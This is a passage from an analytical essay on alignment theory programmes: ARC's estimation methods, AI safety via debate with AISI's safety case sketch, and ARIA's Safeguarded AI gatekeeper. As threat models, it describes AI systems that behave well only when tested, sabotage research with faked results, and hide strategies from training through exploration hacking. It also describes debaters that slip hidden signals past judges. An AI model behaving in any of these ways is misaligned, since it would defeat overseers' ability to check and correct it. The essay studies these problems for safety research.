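Two of their methods used importance sampling, which means deliberately drawing inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then giving each one less weight. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the new scheme, each success counts for p(x)/q(x). For example, suppose the output appears only when two particular tokens turn up in two positions, each with a normal probability of 1/1,000. If the researcher makes each turn up half the time, a quarter of the samples succeed, and each success counts for (2/1,000)², or 1/250,000.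 The average is

¼ × 1/250,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is the right answer, from a handful of samples. One of the two methods adjusted each position separately. The other moved from input to input by changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that matter only in combination.

The remaining two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity without looking for an input that caused the output. The more ambitious, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the activity recorded on each sample into two uncorrelated parts. It assumed the parts were independent and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

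Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number. The method that adjusted positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the one that could find combinations worked better on the larger ones.

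For ARC's intended use, however, the winners had a serious drawback, because they work by finding inputs that trigger the bad output, and developers already search for such inputs and train models on them. Searching for inputs fails when, for example, a model computes a secure hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. An AI system that waits for a signal no tester could guess would pose a similar problem. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in methods like the losing one.

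That was a reasonable judgement, and they would have had little basis for it without a use in mind. But a use can also become an excuse for keeping a losing method if researchers can always reply, whatever the experiment shows, that the method has more potential in some harder case. The argument would have been stronger if Wu and Hilton had also tested a network with a trigger that was hard to find, where their preferred method ought to win. As they acknowledged, the experiment was also far from a real catastrophe, because it dealt with single tokens, which a developer could simply block.

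In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both the scoring and the losing method. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The losing method presumed that uncorrelated quantities were independent, but such quantities can still depend on each other. In practice, this presumption mainly led to overestimates of rare events.

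Their own method reaches the rare event in stages, for instance nine stages that each have a one in ten chance. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could win, because it tended to overestimate. So "estimate the probability of a catastrophe" is too vague a target to rank the methods unless someone also decides how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

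### Trying to beat sampling

In 2025 ARC gave itself a sharper goal, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it says that for every network there is an explanation, no longer than about the size of the network, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output mechanistically and at least as well as sampling does. If sampling gets to run the network 1/ε² times, the algorithm gets the same amount of computing time, and its squared error must be no more than

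ε² × the variance of the output.

The first version allowed an "explanation" that just stated the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring one explanation to work for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

An explanation isn't much use if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the principle requires that an algorithm be able to build the explanation while developers train the network, using no more than about as much compute as the training itself. ARC has a particular reason to watch the training, since most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless, but a record of how training produced them might still help.

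ARC now works through special cases. One of the first was estimating what fraction of a high-dimensional sphere lies on a chosen side of each of several random planes through its centre. For three planes, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of one eighth, which the algorithm then corrects for the angles between the planes.

The best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and passes the results through a fixed function. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, like those of a network before training. A common function replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives an average output of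 0.399. An estimate from 100 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

After a layer or two, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and they depend on one another. The algorithm therefore passes averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer, along with higher-order quantities called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose fixed functions are polynomials.

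In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30 percent, and it beat every other method they tried down to about one in 50 million.

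Developers need to know about networks after training, and ARC has far fewer results for those. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method, perhaps because the algorithm's guarantees stop applying once training has changed the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the project to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the "base case" and trained networks as a much harder step still to come.

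According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC has since invited outsiders to improve the algorithm in a public contest, with later prizes of at least $100,000. At least one entrant had language models do almost all of the research. Nobody could have run a contest like this on the vault problem in 2021, because there was no way to score entries.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical of its larger plan. ARC supported publishing the reasons and recommends the posts on its blog. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses what Matolcsi considered the biggest problem, that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model.

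If someone types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves American political history, which is not in the network, so an algorithm looking for explanations has to accept the pattern as a brute fact of the training data. But then it could also accept "this model behaves well whenever people test it" as a brute fact, and that is the pattern ARC most wants to explain. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would allow the first and rule out the second.

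ARC hoped to avoid the need for a rule by rewarding the algorithm for explaining whatever matters most within a fixed computing budget. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could define the reward. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for connecting them could use up its budget deriving Newton's theory without ever explaining the deception.

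Explanations that refer to goals cause similar trouble. People expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and in a world full of people there is often no shorter explanation. But "the system is good at making the cameras show a diamond" applies equally well to an honest guard and to one that tampers with the cameras. According to *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, outsiders usually raised questions like these within minutes, such as what would happen if the AI built a second robot to tamper with the cameras. Matolcsi could not explain how ARC's answer to that question was supposed to work.

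A colleague at ARC replied that the best case for the research was more modest. A theory of heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, and the two named uses were proofs of concept that ARC might revise. Matolcsi answered that even this theory would have to deal with brute facts. After thinking it over and talking to others, the colleague conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid brute facts, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The colleague still wanted to solve formal cases first, to make the problem of brute facts easier to state.

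A later reply gives a better reason for that order. In a purely computational system, such as a network that learns to find the second-largest number in a list, everything has an explanation in principle, so if ARC fails there, the messiness of the world can't be the reason. Winer's overview also suggests how to handle real data. It is safe to learn from samples how often people ask for help with homework, because nothing has optimised those people to fool the developer. ARC would analyse the model mechanistically, because it has been optimised to look good. That division seems sensible, but it leaves open which of the model's learned habits count as brute facts, and ARC has spent very little time on the question.

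Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of working at about zero and reported that others at ARC usually said 10 to 20 percent. Christiano, who has since returned to lead the group, says about 10 percent, counting only success that comes before AI systems can do the work themselves. He also sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail. This forecast gives funders something definite to check, and no one made a comparable one for agent foundations.

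### What depends on the uses

The named uses mainly affected what ARC would accept as an explanation. An algorithm has to be able to use it, but ARC doesn't mind if no person can understand it. It can require at most about as much compute as training, which rules out many proofs that a pure mathematician would accept. ARC began with the idea of a formal language for heuristic arguments across all of mathematics, but put that project aside to focus on the parts relevant to neural networks.

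ARC named a use in 2021, but this did not provide a test. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. The benchmark came from comparing ARC's methods with sampling, the most ordinary alternative. ICOT's engineers made the equivalent comparison for their own work only after their main project had ended. The random-network result meets ARC's benchmark, but training with the new estimates does not yet. Anomaly detection can't be tested this way until someone states the problem precisely.

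The uses also fell short of a deployment vision. Matolcsi points out that a company might train a base model one year and keep adapting it for years afterwards. If ARC's method has to be applied from the start of training, it would arrive too late for that model, and ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch. Soares worried that developers would commit to a design before the theory was ready, and the same could happen with a single model. Describing who would run the method, and on which models, would have exposed this problem early and might have made explaining already trained networks a higher priority.

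If ARC dropped both uses, some of the mathematics would keep its value. The algorithms for random networks estimate averages more efficiently than sampling, and ARC has extended related methods to estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. Statisticians and physicists might want those results regardless of alignment. They would have much less reason to insist that an estimate be mechanistic, because someone who only wants an accurate number can mix analysis with as much sampling as they like. Hardly anyone would want an explanation that is as long as the network and that no person can read, unless they needed to predict what the network would do on untried inputs.

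## AI safety by debate: theory written to fill a safety argument

ARC named uses for its mathematics but did not say who would run its methods, or on which models. In 2025 UK AISI specified both for another branch of alignment theory, AI safety by debate. It drafted the argument that an AI company might one day give for running a system trained through debate. The draft identifies the theorems and experiments that the argument needs, many of which are still missing.

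### The rules, and the analogy with interactive proofs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only that last point. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

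The theory comes from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. A judge working alone can handle only problems that are quick to solve (P), while a judge who checks one system's solution can handle those whose solutions are quick to check (NP). If two systems debate for many rounds and play perfectly, the same judge can handle all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

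Counting primes shows how debate works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose one debater says 78,500. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts has to be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater splits that half and gives new counts, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge checks a few additions and whether that number is prime.

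Irving and colleagues warned that this was only an analogy, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a neural network, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 percent of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, so the experiment left out much of what makes real arguments hard to judge.

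### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described trials in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Under the new rules, the opponent could question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued.

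They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, is a simple example. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater claims it is because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Splitting the range works for counting primes because the opponent can do the counting, but nobody can factor RSA-2048.

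Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form, so they did not expect this particular example to cause trouble. They were more worried that debaters could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions being studied, and that these looked just like honest ones. In two partly expanded honest arguments, each with around 30 steps, the debaters' largest disagreement about an end point was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. A judge can hardly notice such a difference, but if 30 steps each have a 96 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, all 30 are right less than a third of the time.

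Irving and others had already warned that perfect play might require too much computation. The trials showed that this problem arises in ordinary arguments about physics as well as in specially constructed mathematical cases. This gave theorists the more precise task of finding rules under which an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one.

### Two changes to the rules

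*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers an AI system that drafts a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. One debater writes out every step of an argument that the contract is correct. The other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements also stays the same however long the contract is.

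Obfuscation fails under these rules because every step is written down, so the honest opponent can check them all. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people can check may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. If the system needs 1,000 steps and the version for people needs the cube of that, the debater would have to write a billion. Splitting the argument and following only one branch would avoid writing out so many steps, but would make obfuscation possible again.

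Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the splitting but no longer required the opponent to find the flaw. The new rules work like this:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
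4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error and loses points for getting it wrong. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover has no better information, so it can't expect to gain much by disputing any of these numbers.

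The theorem makes two promises. A truthful prover can secure a minimum average score, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. And for any prover that lies, there is an estimator that can hold the prover's average score close to zero. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims can cause only small errors in the conclusion. More exactly, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

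ρ × ε

of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. This has to hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, two of the 200 are wrong on average, so the chance that 50 or more are wrong is at most 4 percent. Here ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps fails if any step is wrong. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there could be exactly one error every time, in a random place, and the proof would always fail. Here ρ is 100.

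A prover that has only unstable arguments will lose on average even when it is right. The rules are then useless for that question, but they don't reward a false answer. Discussing *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem, because the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate. Barnes also thought the new rules did not solve the original examples. Irving agreed with Barnes's first assessment and hoped for more experiments. It remains unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

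The proof also has weaknesses of a kind that Koblitz and Menezes criticised in cryptography. It limits the estimator's work to a multiple of the prover's, but for q subclaims that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10. It also constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the right answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds it.

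*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested this by having two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters debate questions about long passages of text. Larger models stood in for the human judge. Debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn rather than the small scale, but a trial with one very small model can't rule scale out. They also trained the estimator directly on the right answers to subclaims instead of having it play the theorem's game. The trial is therefore weak evidence about larger models, but it does show that the right incentives aren't enough to produce the promised behaviour.

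The first version of the theorem was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, whereas the corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three theorists who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### A safety case with gaps marked

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a future AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman AI agent for its own research. The company gives the agent questions that would take a person perhaps one to three weeks to answer. The agent works on them for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the agent advises researchers but cannot run code. The main danger the sketch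 considers is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

The company would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good play is feasible, and signs that training has settled | No way to rule out exploration hacking |
| Good play means mostly correct answers | A proof about the rules, and trials with human judges | Stable arguments may be rare, and judges may make systematic errors |
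| The error rate stays low in use | Debate training that continues while the agent works | Doesn't cover settings where a single error could be disastrous |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Analysis of what the agent could do from inside the datacentre | Errors could add up across separate runs |

Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying some strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but say nobody knows how to get a guarantee.

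The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose each run involves 2,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. Each run then contains two bad actions on average. If they occur at random, about one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. But the average would be the same if every fifth run contained ten bad actions and the others contained none, and an agent trying to sabotage research would prefer that pattern. The company would therefore need evidence about how errors cluster, as well as how common they are.

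Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts. The experiments reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But the clearest benefits have come when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, such as a passage of text. A superhuman system would also have an advantage in reasoning, and experiments have not yet shown that debate helps much with that.

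### The Alignment Project and the theory of 2026

AISI based the alignment section of its research agenda on the gaps in the sketch. It also pays outsiders to work on its open problems through the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. This was a substantial addition to the field's funding, as Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026, more than £27 million was available for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The winning projects include work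 in economics, cognitive science and mathematics.

The first grantees have had little time to publish, but researchers at AISI and elsewhere produced several relevant results in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the question requires a calculation with about a billion simple operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge needs to read only 33 bits, 30 to identify that operation and three to check it. This is useful because human time is expensive. But the general theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help with obfuscation.

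Other theorists questioned whether debate needs two AI systems. The 2023 rules used two because the classic theorems about a single prover fail once a calculation depends on answers from a black box, such as a person's judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover methods for some such calculations. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) avoids the same problem by considering only calculations that are robust in a particular sense. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate can be converted into a single-prover method with the same guarantees if its honest opponent is efficient. These results suggest that the field need not rely on debate, since the safety case needs some method of getting correct answers and a single-prover method might provide them.

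In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed that a debater can send hidden signals even when the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater can often win in several ways and may choose the one that serves some other purpose. If the true probability of some step is 50 percent, for example, the debater could say 51 percent to send one signal and 49 percent to send another, and neither error would be large enough for the opponent to challenge successfully. The amount of information hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues also proposed a check for errors that persist across rounds, which limits this particular strategy but gives the judge more work.

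Theorems are less suited to the problem of human judgement. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might judge arguments by what they already believe. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) prompted a model to change a statement's style while keeping its evidence and conclusion fixed. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of wording from that of evidence, and a proof about the rules of debate could not have shown how wording affects judgement.

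### Safety cases as a meeting point

The proposal to direct basic research toward the safety case, as a "use" in Stokes's sense, is modeled on nuclear power. American regulators require engineers to show that a new reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, which means at most about one damaged core per century in a fleet of 100 reactors. Engineers calculate the rate for a design by mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimating how likely each one is. A detailed official guide specifies which methods and assumptions they may use.

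Physicists understand what happens inside a nuclear reactor, which makes it possible to estimate its risk. The researchers behind the proposal compare current AI safety work to estimating that risk without nuclear physics. They acknowledge that nobody can yet make a strong safety case for a sufficiently advanced and dangerous AI system, and call such cases hypothetical. They hope that basic researchers who keep a future safety case in mind will develop the missing science.

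To explain how this could work, they borrow the historian of science Peter Galison's idea of a trading zone, a setting in which groups with different methods and standards exchange results without having to adopt each other's views. The groups often do this around a boundary object, which each understands in its own way but which is definite enough for them to work on together. For example, during the Second World War, physicists saw a radio transmitter as an application of electrodynamics, while engineers saw it as a problem of inputs and outputs. The engineers got better circuits, and the physicists took some of the engineers' habits of thought back to particle physics.

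AISI's sketch could play the same role. A complexity theorist can work on the proof without knowing how to secure a datacentre, and a psychologist can study the judges without following the proof. The range of subjects in the Alignment Project suggests some of this exchange is beginning. However, the wartime groups had a working device and a government that could push them to cooperate. Researchers have much less to test their contributions against when they have only a sketch of a hypothetical argument. Nuclear engineers also have decades of operating experience, and nobody has equivalent experience with superhuman AI.

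### Whether the template favours what is easy to certify

Critics can argue that a fixed template steers theorists towards whatever is easiest to certify. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and leaves out questions that involve value judgements. Correctness is much easier to state in a theorem than the side effects that Holland and colleagues describe. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael also rejected the argument that people could solve alignment by asking a truthful AI system what to do. Theorists could prove a great deal about truthful answers without establishing whether a system is safe.

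*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism based on practice in older safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Research on alignment safety cases has tended to treat the case as a justification that a developer writes after building the system. If theorists fill in such a document one box at a time, they may never ask whether the system should have been designed differently. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the agent, including during deployment. But the sketch takes the company's decision to build a superhuman research agent as given.

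The best reply is that a written template makes it easier to see which problems are being neglected. AISI's sketch shows that exploration hacking is unsolved and that a proof about debate wouldn't solve it. Buhl and colleagues also warn that papers can be true but subtly misleading, which is close to the problem that Holland and colleagues later formalised. Without a template, theorists would still prefer problems they can solve, and their omissions would be harder to notice. The sketch's argument could also still hold if the rules changed, and the Alignment Project accepts proposals on problems outside its list.

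This reply defends the choice of method more convincingly than the allocation of effort. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that many of its alignment questions concern debate because its own teams and collaborators had worked on it, not because debate matters more. The number of debate questions may still draw applicants to the topic. Most of the 2026 theorems described above concern the second claim in the sketch, that good play leads to correct answers, and none provides a guarantee against exploration hacking. If that continues, the second claim could become very well supported while the first has almost no support, even though the argument needs both equally.

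## Safeguarded AI: a programme built on a deployment vision and then changed

UK AISI's sketch describes one company that might someday rely on debate. Another British government body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described a whole way of deploying powerful AI and set aside £59 million to develop it. The programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 with electricity grids and supply chains among its likely first uses. By May 2026 ARIA had cancelled an £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget, and made cybersecurity the first use instead. The theorists kept working under the same contracts.

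### How a gatekeeper would run a power grid

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought that developers relied too much on testing. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that testers who find no problem still learn very little about the prompts they didn't try. A better guarantee would cover every plausible starting condition at once:

P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p, for every C in I.

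Here I is an infinite family of conditions, and p is a level of risk that people have agreed to accept. Nobody can test infinitely many conditions, but a proof can cover them all, just as one short proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even.

Balancing an electricity grid was one of the suggested demonstrations. The operator has to match supply to demand from moment to moment while wind and solar output keep changing. Under the 2024 plan, an AI system would have taken over some of this work in roughly four steps:

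1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model, a mathematical description of the power stations, lines and batteries, and of how demand and the weather vary. People audit it.
2. They write a safety specification, which states what must not happen and how small its probability must be.
3. A more powerful AI system, confined to a secure facility, designs a controller and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
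4. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the controller act only if the proof is valid.

As an invented example, suppose that wind power forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 gigawatts, and that the specification limits the chance of a shortage in any half hour to 1 in 10,000. The AI system first proposes to keep 1.5 gigawatts of spare capacity, which covers errors of up to three standard deviations. The chance of a shortage is then about 1 in 740, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. A revised plan with 2 gigawatts lowers the chance to about 1 in 32,000, and the gatekeeper accepts it.

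As with interactive proofs, nobody has to trust the system that did the searching, only the simple program that checks the result.

A grid controller may also have to act before anyone can check a complete plan. For this case, Dalrymple proposed a backup controller, a cautious program that only tries to keep the system safe. Before the AI system shuts down a gas-fired station, for example, a fast checker works out whether the backup could still maintain the power supply afterwards. The shutdown goes ahead only if the checker confirms this in time. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the present state, which the checker approved one step earlier. By induction, a grid that starts in a state the backup can keep safe will be in such a state at every step.

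### What the proof leaves out

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the general theory. It divides a guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and grades each by how much assurance it provides. In a revised thesis, Dalrymple widened the range of verifiers the programme would accept. Besides proofs of a firm limit on risk, the programme would consider estimates that become accurate only as computing power grows, if developers had also trained them against deliberate attempts to cause errors.

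The guarantee applies to the model of the world, not the world itself, however strong the verifier is. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal proofs need complete rules, which sciences such as biology are far from having. Even with perfect rules, engineers would struggle to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a prover to derive a strong guarantee about the physical world.

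The grid example shows how much harm a small modelling error can do. If the true standard deviation of the wind forecast is 0.7 gigawatts, 2 gigawatts of spare capacity falls short about once in 470 half hours. That is nearly 70 times as often as the proof implied, even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple had anticipated some of this. The thesis restricts early applications to systems that scientists already understand, can measure and can predict, so that the main difficulty is how many parts they have. Modellers who are unsure of a figure can also give a range. If they said only that the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 0.8 gigawatts, the proof would have to hold for the worst case. This is safer but more expensive, since the operator would need about 3 gigawatts of spare capacity instead of the 1.9 that would be enough if the standard deviation were known to be 0.5. Engineers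 would also compare incoming data with the model while the controller runs, and investigate if the two diverged.

These replies are good for a power grid, which engineers have modelled for decades. They are much weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a trustworthy model of how a conversation might lead to harm. Dickson's objection is therefore stronger as a limit on where gatekeepers could work than as a case that they could not work anywhere.

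Writing the specification is just as hard. Dalrymple's example of one, in words, was:

P(someone suffers harm who would have escaped it if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

On a grid, "doing nothing" needs a careful definition. If nobody adjusted supply, there would soon be blackouts, so almost any blackout under the AI system's control would count as one that would have happened anyway. Comparing the system with the current operators would make more sense.

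The period a limit covers matters too, because a year has 17,520 half hours. A controller that only just met a limit of 1 in 10,000 per half hour would cause about 1.75 shortages a year on average. To keep the chance of any shortage in a year below 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need a limit of about 1 in 175 million per half hour.

Such choices determine who bears how much risk, and engineers have no special authority to make them. Dalrymple acknowledged that a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications is dangerous if the people affected have had no say in the specifications. ARIA therefore also funded researchers in economics, law and politics to study how groups with different interests could agree on an acceptable risk.

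### A plan that depended on two forecasts

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each designed to refute a claim that sceptics make: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe systems could not compete economically, and that nobody would use them. For each claim, the thesis described a demonstration that would count against it, which was more definite than anything MIRI's programme ever had.

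Dalrymple also hoped the vision would help persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers until it was safe to do otherwise. In the thesis's simplified game-theoretic model of this choice, people initially expect the safe route to need 30 years of research and earn 3 percent of what unconstrained AI would earn, so nobody wants an agreement. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent, each developer would have a reason to cooperate as long as the others did.

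The figures are rough guesses, but they make explicit that the plan depended on AI progress being slow enough for a decade or so of research to matter, and on international agreement being at least possible.

The work started with theory, for which ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million. Dalrymple had meant to look for applications last, but moved that call to second after readers of the first thesis worried about whether anyone could apply the results. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams across Britain had won funding in this area. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before choosing what to build, groundwork that pure theorists seldom attempt.

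### Cancelling the machine-learning award

The £18 million was for a single nonprofit organisation to adapt leading AI models for the gatekeeper. It would train them to help experts write world models, to reason reliably about those world models, to verify plans and to produce safe controllers. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), an April call for proposals, offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing full applications. The agency warned that it might choose none of them.

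In the call, applicants also had to say how well off-the-shelf tools already did on the measures of success they proposed, and forecast how those results would change over two years through both their own work and general progress in AI. ARIA repeated these questions in June, when it opened the competition for the full award, with a deadline of 1 October. ICOT's planners had no comparable requirement.

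In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the competition. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple therefore expected that many of the capabilities the award was meant to produce would soon arrive without it. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that they would more likely than not select nobody. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive quickly agreed.

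The reasoning holds even if the award would have gone to an excellent team. Suppose the team needed two years to produce some capability. The award would deliver it three years sooner if general-purpose models would otherwise take five years to reach it, but no sooner if they would take eighteen months.

ARIA had spent little on this part of the plan, but applicants had put a lot of work into it. A full proposal was 30 to 50 pages long, and each team had to find outside backers willing to commit at least £3.6 million if it won. When a funder announces a detailed target and then withdraws it, the people who prepared to meet it lose much more than the funder does.

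Some months later, ARIA changed the programme's first application in a separate notice, reproduced in its *Safeguarded AI*. It cancelled a planned call for physical applications, let existing projects finish, and put cybersecurity first. The original aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than opening a general-purpose chat system to everyone, on the assumption that developers might keep models with dangerous uses off the open market. ARIA wrote that progress had been so fast that it ended up "falsifying the hypothesis".

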